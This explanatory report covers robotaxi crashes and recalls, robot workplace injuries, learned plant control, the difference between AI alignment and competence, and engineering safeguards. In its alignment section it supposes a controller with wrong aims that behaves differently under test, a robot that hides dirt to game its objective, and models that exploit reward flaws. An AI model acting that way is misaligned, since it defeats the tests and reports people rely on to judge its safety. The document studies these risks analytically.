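The study found 41 crashes involving driverless cars run by Cruise, which stopped its driverless service in 2023. It gives no crash rate for Cruise because the company had not published its mileage and NHTSA does not require companies to report it.

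Teoh and colleagues list other faults in the crash records. Companies file several records for one crash, and nothing marks the most complete one. Companies also black out parts of the descriptions, and sometimes all of the text. The records show whether automation was on within 30 seconds of the crash, but researchers need to know who or what was driving just before impact. The records also don't distinguish between a remote person who steers and one who only gives advice. The team concluded that reading every description by hand can't continue as fleets grow. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said the current system could not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

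Jang had a language model read the descriptions, and its answers reflected the companies' point of view. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Jang also found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed, and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Companies tow a car that can't restart its automation even if the damage is slight, so counting tows would exaggerate the severity of their crashes.

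### What the data say about deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crash in the federal reports up to the end of 2024. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in about one fatal crash per 45 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have about a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crash in the 50 million miles Waymo drove, so the absence of one is only weak evidence that Waymo's rate is lower.

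Waymo's later releases count deaths under "serious injury or worse" and do not list them separately. The company says its cars have not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison of deaths alone. At least two people have died in crashes involving its driverless cars. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a group of vehicles at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo that had stopped for a pedestrian, and another vehicle then hit the rider. Neither account blames the Waymo, but the benchmark would also count such a crash if a human had been driving in the Waymo's place.

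Waymo's figures imply three serious crashes, so at most three were fatal, unless the "unknown" cases include others. At the human rate in the IIHS data, 271.3 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes. Even if all three of Waymo's were fatal, there would be about a 15% chance of seeing three or fewer at the human rate. Waymo has now driven nearly the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, but that distance was enough only if there were no deaths.

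The company has also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The results suggest that the software would prevent many deaths, but the simulations cover only the kinds of crash that human drivers have.

### Defects across the whole fleet

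Waymo recalled its driverless cars three times between December 2025 and July 2026. Each recall covered more than 3,000 vehicles and concerned a mistake that any car in the fleet could make.

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The sensors had provided the necessary information, so the failure was in the car's response. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles with this defect. The same day, Waymo used weather rules and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads at risk of flooding. It was still working on a permanent fix in May.

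Waymo cars drove into construction zones on three days in spring 2026. One car drove past ramp-closure signs into a Phoenix freeway work zone on 11 April, and five did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the defect to software that sometimes failed to recognize the zone and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June and resumed service on 25 June. The recall report, dated 2 July, covers 3,871 vehicles.

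These are common-cause failures triggered by roadworks, and 12 of the 13 listed events happened on two days. The April measures did not prevent the May events, probably because they dealt mainly with closures planned in advance, while the cars in May failed among traffic cones.

Neither report describes an injury, so these events did not affect the serious-crash rate. The published comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to compare. A mistake at freeway speed among road workers could be far worse than a typical city crash, and the 271.3 million miles give almost no information about how often such a mistake would happen.

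A larger fleet also drives more miles before a defect is fixed. Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week. If a defect took two months to find and fix, the cars would drive about 35 million miles with it.

### Stopped school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars have features that keep them from blocking buses. On 20 August 2025 the company issued software that changed how the cars predict other road users' behavior. From then on, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove past the bus.

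NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) sets out what followed. The software reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known case came on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and every car received a fix between 5 and 17 November. By then Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The recall in December covered 3,067 vehicles. The features for giving way to buses had not caused this behaviour before the update, so a change to one part of the software had made another part dangerous.

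The school district in Austin counted 19 violations that autumn, about 1.5 a week. In one, a student was still in the road when the car drove past. In a letter that NHTSA published, the district said five of the violations came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. The rollout lasted until 17 November, so old software could explain some of the five. The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools when children were arriving or leaving. Waymo declined and said the fix had made its cars better than human drivers at this task, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

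The violations continued, and School Transportation News put Austin's total at 24 by 20 January 2026. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one of the new cases, which occurred on 12 January.

An empty Waymo met an oncoming school bus on a road with a 35 mph limit and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a query to a remote helper in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The helper answered "No". The car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, but nobody was hurt.

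In this case the controller stopped and asked for help when it was unsure, as its designers would want. The mistake came from the human check, so a software update aimed at the car's reasoning would not have prevented it. The helper's answer might have been an isolated slip, or the picture on the screen might have been poor. The NTSB has not yet given a cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

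On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after the company said the fix was complete, and mentions six violations in Atlanta. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation depends on someone recording the violation; Austin's case came to light because the bus had cameras.

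Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, as five did in the January case, four of them while the Waymo was stationary. Waymo may be right that its cars now do better than human drivers, but judging that would require a failure rate per demand, meaning the share of stopped school buses that its cars passed illegally. Neither the district's count nor the recall report gives the number of stopped buses the cars encountered. The crash rate can't answer the question either, because it leaves out illegal passes that don't cause a crash.

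### More crashes at a lower rate

Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, and another 186 occurred in 2026 by 5 October. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, takes these counts from a public dashboard built by researcher Matthew Raifman and colleagues. Meanwhile, the company's crash rate fell from 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026.

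The number of crashes rose while the rate per mile fell because the cars drove much farther. In 2024 they drove about 5 million miles in Los Angeles and had nearly 14 crashes per million miles. From January 2025 to June 2026 they drove about 62 million miles. If the crashes of 2026 came at a steady pace, there were around 340 in those 18 months, or between five and six per million miles. The distance grew twelvefold and the rate fell by more than half, so the count rose about fivefold.

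Part of the fall in the rate may come from a change in reporting rules. Until June 2025, companies had to report any physical contact to NHTSA. New rules then set a minimum level of damage, so some bumps that counted in 2024 would not count now. The very high rate for 2023 is also based on a small number of miles.

Most of the crashes were minor. Just over 80% of those in 2026 caused no apparent injury, about 15% caused a possible injury, and less than 1%, which must be one crash, involved a suspected serious injury. The robotaxi was standing still in 82 of the 186 crashes.

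The count still matters to Los Angeles residents because it measures how often these cars are in crashes on the city's streets. Whether the cars make the streets safer depends on how much human driving they replace. At Waymo's published injury rates, each robotaxi mile has to replace only about 0.18 miles of human driving to reduce total injury crashes. A service that mostly replaces ordinary car trips would easily meet that threshold, but one that mostly draws people from trains or sends empty cars around the city might not.

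### Factory robots

Robots have no record comparable to Waymo's. The best data cover deaths and injuries but not the hours that robots worked, and nearly all the robots involved followed fixed programs.

Larry Layne, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, searched national records of workplace deaths from 1992 to 2017 and found 41 that involved robots. Most of the robots were fixed in place. In 78% of cases, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance. The search used keywords, so it would have missed any robot-related death recorded without them.

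A later study by Sanders, Şener and Chen used reports of severe injuries that employers sent to the federal workplace safety agency between 2015 and 2022. It found 77 robot accidents:

- 54 with fixed robots, which injured 66 people, mainly through finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso
- 23 with mobile robots, which injured 27 people, mainly through fractures of the legs and feet

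Those reports leave out the many states that run their own safety agencies, and employers only have to report serious injuries, such as amputations or those that put someone in hospital.

Even a rough death rate requires a guess about the number of machines. If American workplaces had an average of 150,000 industrial robots between 1992 and 2017, then 41 deaths would be about one per 95,000 robot-years. But nobody counted how long the robots ran, or how much of that time a person was within reach. Most of these robots worked behind fences, so there may have been only a few hours in each robot-year when anyone could be hurt.

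The records are more useful for showing how people get hurt. Maintenance is dangerous because a worker goes inside the fence and the machine may start unexpectedly. That danger doesn't depend on how the controller was made, but learned perception could add others. In November 2023 a robot arm at a vegetable-packing site in South Korea seized a man who was inspecting it and crushed him against a conveyor belt. Police accounts in the press said the robot had apparently mistaken him for a box of peppers, but didn't establish whether its recognition software was a trained model.

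### Humanoid robots

Humanoids have a much shorter record, and it consists mostly of videos and allegations. In February 2025 a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree lurched toward spectators at a festival before security staff pulled it back. That July another Unitree robot, hanging from a tether in a workshop, kicked and swung its arms violently near its handlers. Its operator, the robot-fighting company REK, said someone had run a whole-body policy while the robot's feet were off the ground.

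The workshop case is a clear example of distribution shift, if REK's explanation is right. A balance policy learns to move the legs until the body is steady. With no floor under the robot's feet, no movement has the expected effect, so the policy may keep making larger movements.

In a November 2025 lawsuit, Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the American company Figure AI, alleged that its robots were strong enough to fracture a skull. He also alleged that one had malfunctioned and cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door while an employee stood nearby. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance.

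None of this gives a failure rate, because no public count exists of the hours that humanoids have worked near people, and no rule makes companies report every accident, as driverless-car companies must. AGIBOT alone has shipped 15,000 robots, but a shipped robot may work all day, stand in a showroom or sit unused. The company's factory livestream does give its hours, but 64 hours is far too few to reveal a rare injury.

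### Learned control in working plants

A few industrial plants already use policies trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to set their valves. The best-known case is a Japanese chemical plant owned by JSR, where the control company Yokogawa ran such a policy on a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling. Operators had been setting the column's valves by hand because ordinary automatic control had not worked.

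The engineers first trained the policy on a simulator and checked its choices against past plant data. In early 2022 the policy controlled the column for 35 days without a break. It kept liquid levels and product quality within limits while making good use of waste heat, even as the outside temperature changed. In 2023 the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, adopted the system permanently after running it for almost a year and reported that it used about 40% less steam than manual control. Yokogawa has since installed several learned controllers at Saudi Aramco's Fadhili gas plant.

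These results show that a learned controller can run part of a real plant for months and save energy. They are much weaker evidence about rare failures. Thirty-five days is 840 hours, so even if no dangerous failure occurred, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of one every 280 hours. A full year without one would lower the bound to about one every 2,900 hours. Demonstrating the weakest safety level in IEC 61508 would take 300,000 failure-free hours, or about 34 years on one column.

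Other plants could add to that total if their owners published what happened. The companies report energy savings and product quality, but there is no public count of the hours that learned controllers have run in chemical plants, or of the times when an operator or a shutdown system had to intervene. The US Chemical Safety Board has required plants to report serious accidental releases since 2020, but its form has no question about whether a learned controller was setting the valves.

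## Why can a controller with the right aims still act unsafely?

Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses and drove into floodwater, but nothing in the recall filings suggests that the cars had goals their makers would have rejected. Much AI safety research deals with a different danger, that a system will have the wrong goals. Eliminating that danger would prevent some physical accidents, but many would still happen.

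### What intent alignment covers

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls a system aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. He used the more specific name "intent alignment" in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). The definition covers motives but not knowledge or ability. A human assistant who tries hard to help may still misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect. Teaching the assistant more would improve their work without making them more aligned.

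Competence is how well a system achieves its aims. Safety is separate from both. The National Academies consider a system safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates, and that risk depends on the people and objects around the machine as well as on the controller. For example, a robot arm that moves without checking its path may be safe inside a locked cage but may kill someone in a kitchen.

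Aims and safety can therefore combine in four ways, as in this example of two hospital robots:

| | Safe behaviour | Unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Right aims | A delivery robot bringing lunch sees a patient's cane in its path and waits. | In dim light, the robot misses the cane and knocks the patient over. |
| Wrong aims | A cleaning robot has learned to hide dirt from its camera instead of removing it. It pushes crumbs under a bed. | The robot pushes a patient's oxygen tube under the bed, and the tube comes loose. |

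Each robot's aims stay the same across the columns. The cleaning robot could work for months among crumbs without hurting anyone, so a clean safety record is weak evidence of a machine's aims.

We can distinguish the two unsafe cases by asking what each robot would have done with correct information. The delivery robot would have waited if it had recognized the cane, so it needs better perception. The cleaning robot would have acted the same way even with information about what the tube was for, because its training never taught it to protect patients.

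The test is harder to apply to real controllers. Christiano says that nobody knows exactly what "trying" means for a trained model, and warns against equating a model's motives with its training objective. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but most people don't treat that as their only goal. Christiano adds that the idea may not apply to a very simple system that can't recognize the person it serves. A network that sets valves in a distillation column is probably such a system. For such a controller, "right aims" can only mean that its actions would serve its designers' purpose if its picture of the world were correct.

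### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped on top of her and then dragged her along the road. Cruise (2024) released two reports it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering firm Exponent. Koopman (2024) combined their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
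| −7.9 to −5.3 | The pedestrian crosses the Cruise car's lane against the signal. The car predicts that she will be gone when it arrives, and speeds up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph. |
| −2.9 | A Nissan with a human driver hits her at 21.7 mph in the next lane, where she has stopped for oncoming traffic. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead. |
| −0.25 | The car starts to brake and steer. |
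| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph. |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath. |
| 1.83 | The car moves again to pull over. |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. |

The Nissan's driver fled. The pedestrian survived with severe injuries.

The software had tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan, and their predicted paths crossed almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her. It checked whether either would enter the car's path, but not whether they would hit each other. In its analysis for Cruise, Exponent concludes that the second collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the first. That seems inconsistent with Exponent's calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented contact, since the Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds before that. Exponent is more convincing when it says that a human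 driver, who needs two or three seconds to respond to a surprise at night, would probably have hit her too.

A human driver would probably not have dragged her, however. The software had two main responses to a collision: stop immediately and stay there, or pull over to the outermost lane, away from traffic. It chose between them partly by where the impact was, which it worked out from where its tracking system had placed nearby objects just before the collision. At that moment the car's own body hid most of the pedestrian from its lidar, which detected only a raised leg bent toward the next lane. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact and selected the pull-over response.

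The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the place where it had stopped and searched for another. A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not identify or track them. Her body resisted the car's movement, so one rear wheel turned at a different speed from the others. The car treated the mismatch as a fault and stopped. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

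Pulling over was meant to protect people, and after most minor bumps it does. The software would have kept the car where it was if it had registered a frontal impact, so its aim was acceptable but its information about the pedestrian was wrong. Cruise called the intended end state a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the industry's definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest available risk.

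Koopman mainly objects that the car moved without waiting for help. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. Waiting would have done little more than block a lane. Koopman suspects that public anger over stranded robotaxis had pushed Cruise to clear the road quickly. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), he adds that a safety driver in the car could also have prevented the dragging.

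Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 copies of the software. The company estimated that a defect in it could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven just over five million miles by then, so the chance of at least one such collision over that distance was between 5% and 39%. Over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, a defect with the same rate would cause between 3 and 27 such collisions.

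Cruise's updated software would have kept the car still in the same situation. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the federal investigation, reports five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians, three of them with injuries. In all five, the car had acted to avoid the person.

### Hazards when nothing is broken

Exponent found no faulty hardware or software in the Cruise car. The crash therefore falls outside ISO 26262, which assumes that a car is safe as long as it does what its designers intended. The companion standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers it instead.

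The standard calls the underlying weakness a "functional insufficiency", of which there are two types. In an insufficiency of specification, the designers failed to say what the car should do, or said the wrong thing. In a performance insufficiency, the sensors or software can't do what the design requires. Either may be harmless for years until a "triggering condition" activates it and the car behaves hazardously. Harm then follows only if someone is in danger and nobody regains control in time. ISO (2022) names machine learning as a technology for which such weaknesses are particularly relevant.

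The Cruise crash involved both types of insufficiency. The car could not locate a person too low and close for its lidar, which is a performance insufficiency. Its design also allowed it to move after hitting someone without first locating them, which is an insufficiency of specification. According to Cruise's recall report, the triggering condition was a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. Better sensors would have helped with the first problem, but a simple rule against moving would have prevented the dragging.

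ISO 21448 calls for developers to look for unknown hazardous scenarios as well as test the known ones, but it provides no way to know when they have found enough. Some Cruise employees called the crash an "insane hypothetical" that no one could have planned for. Koopman replies that a developer's sense of what is reasonable should not replace a methodical search. But no search would find every way a person can end up under a car, so a rule that covers many unlisted cases, such as staying still after any contact with a person, is more useful than a longer list.

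Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, made a broader argument about such accidents in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*. Older models treat an accident as a chain of failures, each causing the next. In Leveson's model, STAMP, an accident happens when a system fails to enforce the limits that keep it safe, such as the rule that a car must not move while a person is under it. Software, operators, managers and regulators all help enforce these limits, and an accident can follow when each does its own job correctly but the jobs don't fit together. The magazine Control quotes Leveson as calling safety an "emergent property", one that appears only when the parts interact in their surroundings.

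In this view, a command is not safe or unsafe in itself. Leveson and Thomas's handbook lists four ways in which a command can lead to a hazard:

- the controller doesn't give it when it is needed
- the controller gives it when it causes a hazard
- the command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- the command stops too soon or lasts too long

The order to pull over belongs to the second group. If an engineer had asked in advance when pulling over would be dangerous, there is a fair chance they would have listed the case where someone is under the car.

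The aircraft batteries that malfunctioned in 2013 provide another example. Thomas (2016) describes how a power unit responded to low battery voltage by shutting down various electronics, including the ventilation, so the crew could not direct the smoke out of the cabin. This happened even though the software met all its requirements, because the requirements themselves were unsafe.

A system can therefore be safe without being reliable, or reliable without being safe. A robot that fails to start on half of all mornings is unreliable but quite safe. The Cruise car carried out its pullover as designed, so making each part more reliable would not have helped the pedestrian.

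It is harder to tell whether a neural network is broken than whether a mechanical part is. A valve that sticks has departed from its written specification, but a network has only its training examples as a specification. If it fails to recognize a leg beside a wheel, and no example showed one, nobody can say whether it has malfunctioned. Leveson avoids this question by identifying which limit the whole machine broke.

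### Do robot models know what is dangerous?

Language models are trained on text about scalds, falls and electric shocks, so a robot built on one may have more information about danger than any earlier controller. Pierre Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 with the ASIMOV benchmark, described in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They used hospital injury reports and altered pictures of real scenes to create situations a robot might face, then asked models whether an action would be acceptable. The best setup agreed with human judgement 84.3% of the time and disagreed in about one case in six. The model in that setup followed a "constitution", a written list of rules that another program had generated from examples. These rules worked better than human-written rules or no rules.

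A second version, ASIMOV-2.0, came out later in 2025. It adds generated videos in which a scene turns from safe to dangerous, and tests whether a model detects the danger and intervenes. It also tests whether models stay within the physical limits of a particular robot, such as how much it can lift.

Choosing what to do is harder than judging an action someone else describes. In *SafeAgentBench* (2024), Sheng Yin and colleagues tested language-model agents on 750 simulated household tasks, many of them hazardous. Even the most cautious agent refused only about 10% of the hazardous tasks that came with detailed instructions. Today's models may well refuse far more, but these agents show that knowing about a hazard and declining to cause it are separate abilities.

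Perfect answers to written safety questions would not show that a robot moves safely. In a written test, the model reads that a cup is hot and that a child is reaching for it. A working robot has to detect both facts with its cameras in time to act. It must then turn its judgement into forces and positions, often through a separate network that the language model directs but doesn't fully control. Suppose a robot recognizes 99% of dangers described in words, spots 95% of those it understands when they appear on camera, and moves correctly in 98% of the cases it spots. It would mishandle about one danger in 13, despite scoring 99% on the written test.

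The motion tests described earlier support this. Questions about microwaves would not have revealed that GR00T usually did damage when it opened one. The conventional planner avoided every collision, although it had no verbal knowledge of danger.

Tests like ASIMOV are more useful for showing that a model is unsafe to put in control of a robot than for showing that it is safe. For example, a model that approves of handing hot coffee to a toddler shouldn't control an arm that can do it.

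### Consistent and erratic errors

If a machine has a wrong aim, it should tend to err in the same direction each time. Alexander Hägele, Aryo Gema and colleagues used this idea in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) to study how AI models fail. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

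Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. An incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 means its errors have no consistent direction.

The tests included science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, along with small networks trained to imitate a simple optimizing program. The longer models spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger models tended to be more coherent on easy tasks, but were often no better on hard ones, and sometimes worse. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

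The split between average error and scatter affects how often a machine makes rare, large errors. Suppose two robots put cups on a table, and a cup falls if it lands 8 centimetres too close to the edge. Robot A places cups 3 centimetres too close on average, with a typical scatter of 1 centimetre. Robot B is off by 1 centimetre on average, with a typical scatter of 3 centimetres.

| | Average squared error | Incoherence | Cups that fall, if the scatter follows a bell curve |
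|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 10 | 10% | about 1 in 3.5 million |
| Robot B | 10 | 90% | about 1 in 100 |

The two robots have the same average error, but the erratic one drops tens of thousands of times as many cups. Robot A is also easier to fix, because moving its target by 3 centimetres removes nearly all the error. But if its offset were 12 centimetres, Robot A would drop almost every cup, in every kitchen that used it.

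The study gives only limited support to the view that aims matter less than competence. Incoherence is a share of the error, so it can rise while a model improves. If Robot A's offset fell from 3 centimetres to 1, its squared error would drop from 10 to 2, but its incoherence would rise from 10% to 50%. A consistent error can also have a cause other than a wrong aim. The Cruise software, for example, would presumably have pulled over every time it received the same sensor data. None of the tests involved a physical machine, and the errors of controllers may be more repeatable than those of language models, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, whereas many controllers always give the same output for the same input.

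### Why wrong aims could still be worse

Improving a controller tends to reduce errors of competence but not to correct a wrong aim, which a more capable machine may pursue more effectively. A wrong aim can also make failures systematic, because every copy of the controller would act on it wherever it conflicts with what people want. Calculations that assume independent failures would then understate how bad the worst years could be, as they do for any shared defect.

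Wrong aims would also undermine the statistics. If a controller's aims led it to behave differently under test, a bound from the rule of three would apply only to the test, and more hours of the same test would not help. Systematic errors, unlike random ones, might depend on whether anyone is measuring them.

The crashes and recalls of driverless cars so far include no clear case of a controller pursuing the wrong aim. They came from mistakes in perception, prediction, requirements and human supervision. But they are weak evidence about future machines, because the idea of an aim barely applies to most of the controllers involved. It applies better to a general-purpose model that plans a robot's whole day. Hägele and colleagues argue that if consistent pursuit of a hidden goal is less likely, research on badly specified goals, and on models that exploit flaws in their rewards, becomes relatively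 more important.

### What alignment does buy

An aligned controller would try to avoid harm that its designers never mentioned, so it would probably stop when unsure, accept correction and report its faults.

Christiano expects an aligned system to decide whether to ask a question by weighing how important the decision is, how confident it is and how annoying the question would be. For a machine near people, that becomes a simple rule:

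pause if chance of harm × severity of harm > cost of pausing

If a serious injury counts as a million times worse than a ten-second delay, a robot should pause for ten seconds whenever it estimates that doing so would avoid more than a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury. In practice the threshold would have to be looser, or the robot would hardly move. Stopping can also be dangerous, as when a car stops on a railway crossing or a drone shuts off its motors in flight.

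The rule works only if the controller has some doubt. The Cruise software had none that affected its choice, so a stronger wish to protect the pedestrian would not have kept the car still. Silent failures in general get past it. Suppose that half the failures in the hypothetical warehouse come with enough doubt for the robot to notice, and that it handles 80% of those safely:

remaining harm = original harm × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8)

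The fleet's serious injuries fall from 0.4 a year to 0.24. Perfect handling would reduce them only to 0.2, because half of the failures give no warning. Reducing those failures requires better perception, or a controller that estimates its own uncertainty more accurately.

Accepting correction matters most after something has gone wrong. In San Francisco, emergency workers used the Cruise car's communication link to ask remote staff to keep it still while they freed the woman, and it stayed still. A machine that kept pursuing its task despite such an order could have injured her further. Machines that accept correction also let a company pause a fleet or replace its software without resistance, which limits how many miles they drive with a known defect.

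If the warehouse company's robots reported their faults honestly, including those that harm nobody, the company would have the counts it needs to notice a change in its failure rate. But a robot can report only the failures it detects. The Cruise car recorded a wheel slipping but did not detect the person underneath.

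## What limits the harm when the controller fails?

A robot can't correct a failure it doesn't detect, so engineers add limits that work whether or not the controller notices anything wrong. Each limit lowers one of the factors in expected harm: exposure, the chance that a failure reaches someone, or severity. The hypothetical warehouse fleet averages 0.4 serious injuries a year, and three measures might change that as follows:

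| Measure | What it lowers | Serious injuries a year with this measure alone |
|---|---|---|
| Keep people out of half the aisles while robots work | Exposure, by half | 0.2 |
| Add a scanner that prevents 90% of contacts | Chance of reaching someone, from 5% to 0.5% | 0.04 |
| Slow the robots so that 2.5% of contacts cause serious injury instead of 10% | Severity, to a quarter | 0.1 |

All three together would cut the average to 0.005 serious injuries a year, or one every 200 years, if none weakens the others. The controller would still get one movement in a million wrong.

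### Keeping people and machines apart

The oldest measure is a fence with a gate that cuts the robot's power when someone opens it. Agility Robotics, the American maker of the humanoid Digit, writes in *Built for the Real World* that every Digit it has deployed works behind barriers whenever its movement or balance could endanger employees. A fence needs no information about what the controller is doing, so it protects people outside it equally well against every kind of mistake, but it doesn't protect maintenance workers who go inside.

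Fences also take up space. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) quotes an Agility executive as saying that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs its own 10-by-20 enclosure. If those dimensions are in feet, the enclosures would cover 30,000 square feet.

Driverless cars can't be fenced off, so their makers limit the operating conditions instead. A ban on freeways is easier to enforce than a ban on deep water, because it needs only a map and the car's position. A ban on deep water requires the car to recognize deep water and respond correctly. The Waymo car that drove into a flood recognized the deep water but did not respond correctly.

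### Speed, mass and force

The energy that a moving machine can deliver in a collision depends on its mass m and speed v:

kinetic energy = ½mv²

A machine's kinetic energy is proportional to its mass and to the square of its speed, so halving the speed quarters the energy, while halving the mass only halves it. A two-tonne car at 40 mph has about 6,700 times as much kinetic energy as a 30-kilogram delivery robot at 4 mph.

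As speed falls, peak force falls more slowly than energy. If a person's chest acts like a spring of stiffness k, it compresses until it has absorbed all the energy, and the peak force is v√(mk), where m is the moving mass and v is its speed at impact. The table assumes a robot arm with a moving mass of 10 kilograms, a chest stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, a person who can't move backward, and braking at 5 metres per second squared.

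| Arm speed | Energy | Peak force | Braking distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 5 joules | 500 newtons | 10 cm |
| 0.5 m/s | 1.25 joules | 250 newtons | 2.5 cm |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.3 joules | 125 newtons | 0.6 cm |

Lower speed also prevents some collisions, because braking distance shrinks as fast as kinetic energy. But a speed limit alone doesn't make every machine safe. According to Yang and colleagues, the lawsuit against Figure AI alleges that its robots could hit with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. If force is proportional to speed, those robots would still exceed the fracture level at half speed. An arm that pins someone against a wall can also keep pushing after it has stopped moving, so it needs a limit on motor force too. The harm also depends on the tool, since a force of 125 newtons is much more dangerous through a screwdriver than through a padded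 gripper.

Slower robots do less work, so many are designed to slow down only when a sensor detects someone nearby. The speed limit then depends on the sensor detecting people reliably.

### A simple controller in reserve

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s to get the benefits of a complicated controller without having to prove that it is safe. It pairs that controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. In each control cycle:

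1. The complicated controller, here the learned policy, proposes a command.
2. A monitor works out whether the simple controller could still keep the machine safe after one more cycle under the learned policy.
3. If it could, the command goes through. If not, the simple controller takes over until the machine is well clear of danger.

Sha's best-known example is the Boeing 777, whose flight computers had a sophisticated set of control laws and a simpler set based on those of the older 747.

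Suppose a warehouse vehicle is moving toward a wall at 2 metres per second. Its simple controller only brakes, at 2 metres per second squared, so the vehicle needs 1 metre to stop. The monitor checks ten times a second. Between checks, the learned policy could speed the vehicle up to 2.1 metres per second and cover 0.2 metres. Stopping from that speed takes 1.1 metres, so the monitor has to hand control to the simple controller 1.3 metres from the wall rather than 1 metre.

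If a monitor can override the learned policy and apply the brakes, engineers have to verify only the monitor and the brakes, and they can retrain the policy without repeating that work. It is hard to find a simple backup controller that is good enough. Braking works for a slow vehicle in an aisle, but nobody has a simple controller that can drive a car out of a busy junction or keep a humanoid upright on a wet ramp.

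*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) tested a related design, a filter on the actions of a learned driving policy, in four simple simulated settings. The filter starts each run with a risk budget and measures risk by closeness to other vehicles. At each step, it divides the remaining budget by the number of steps left to set a risk limit, lowers that limit in dense or changing traffic, and replaces any action that exceeds it.

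The average collision rate fell from 8.2% to 0.7%, which would still be far too high for a real car. Tomashevskiy proves that every action stays within the risk limit, assuming that an acceptable fallback action always exists. The proof covers estimated closeness rather than collisions, so the remaining crashes don't contradict it.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function makes the limit gradual, so that the safeguard adjusts the policy's commands instead of taking over all at once. Engineers choose a function h of the machine's state that is zero or more when the machine is safe and negative when it isn't. The filter then allows only commands that satisfy:

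dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

Here dh/dt is how fast h changes under the command, and α is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero. Far from danger, h is large and may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, the filter allows it to fall only slowly, and at zero it allows no fall. If α(h) is γh, for some constant γ, then h can never drop below h(0)e^(−γt). This bound is always positive if the machine starts safe, so the machine stays safe.

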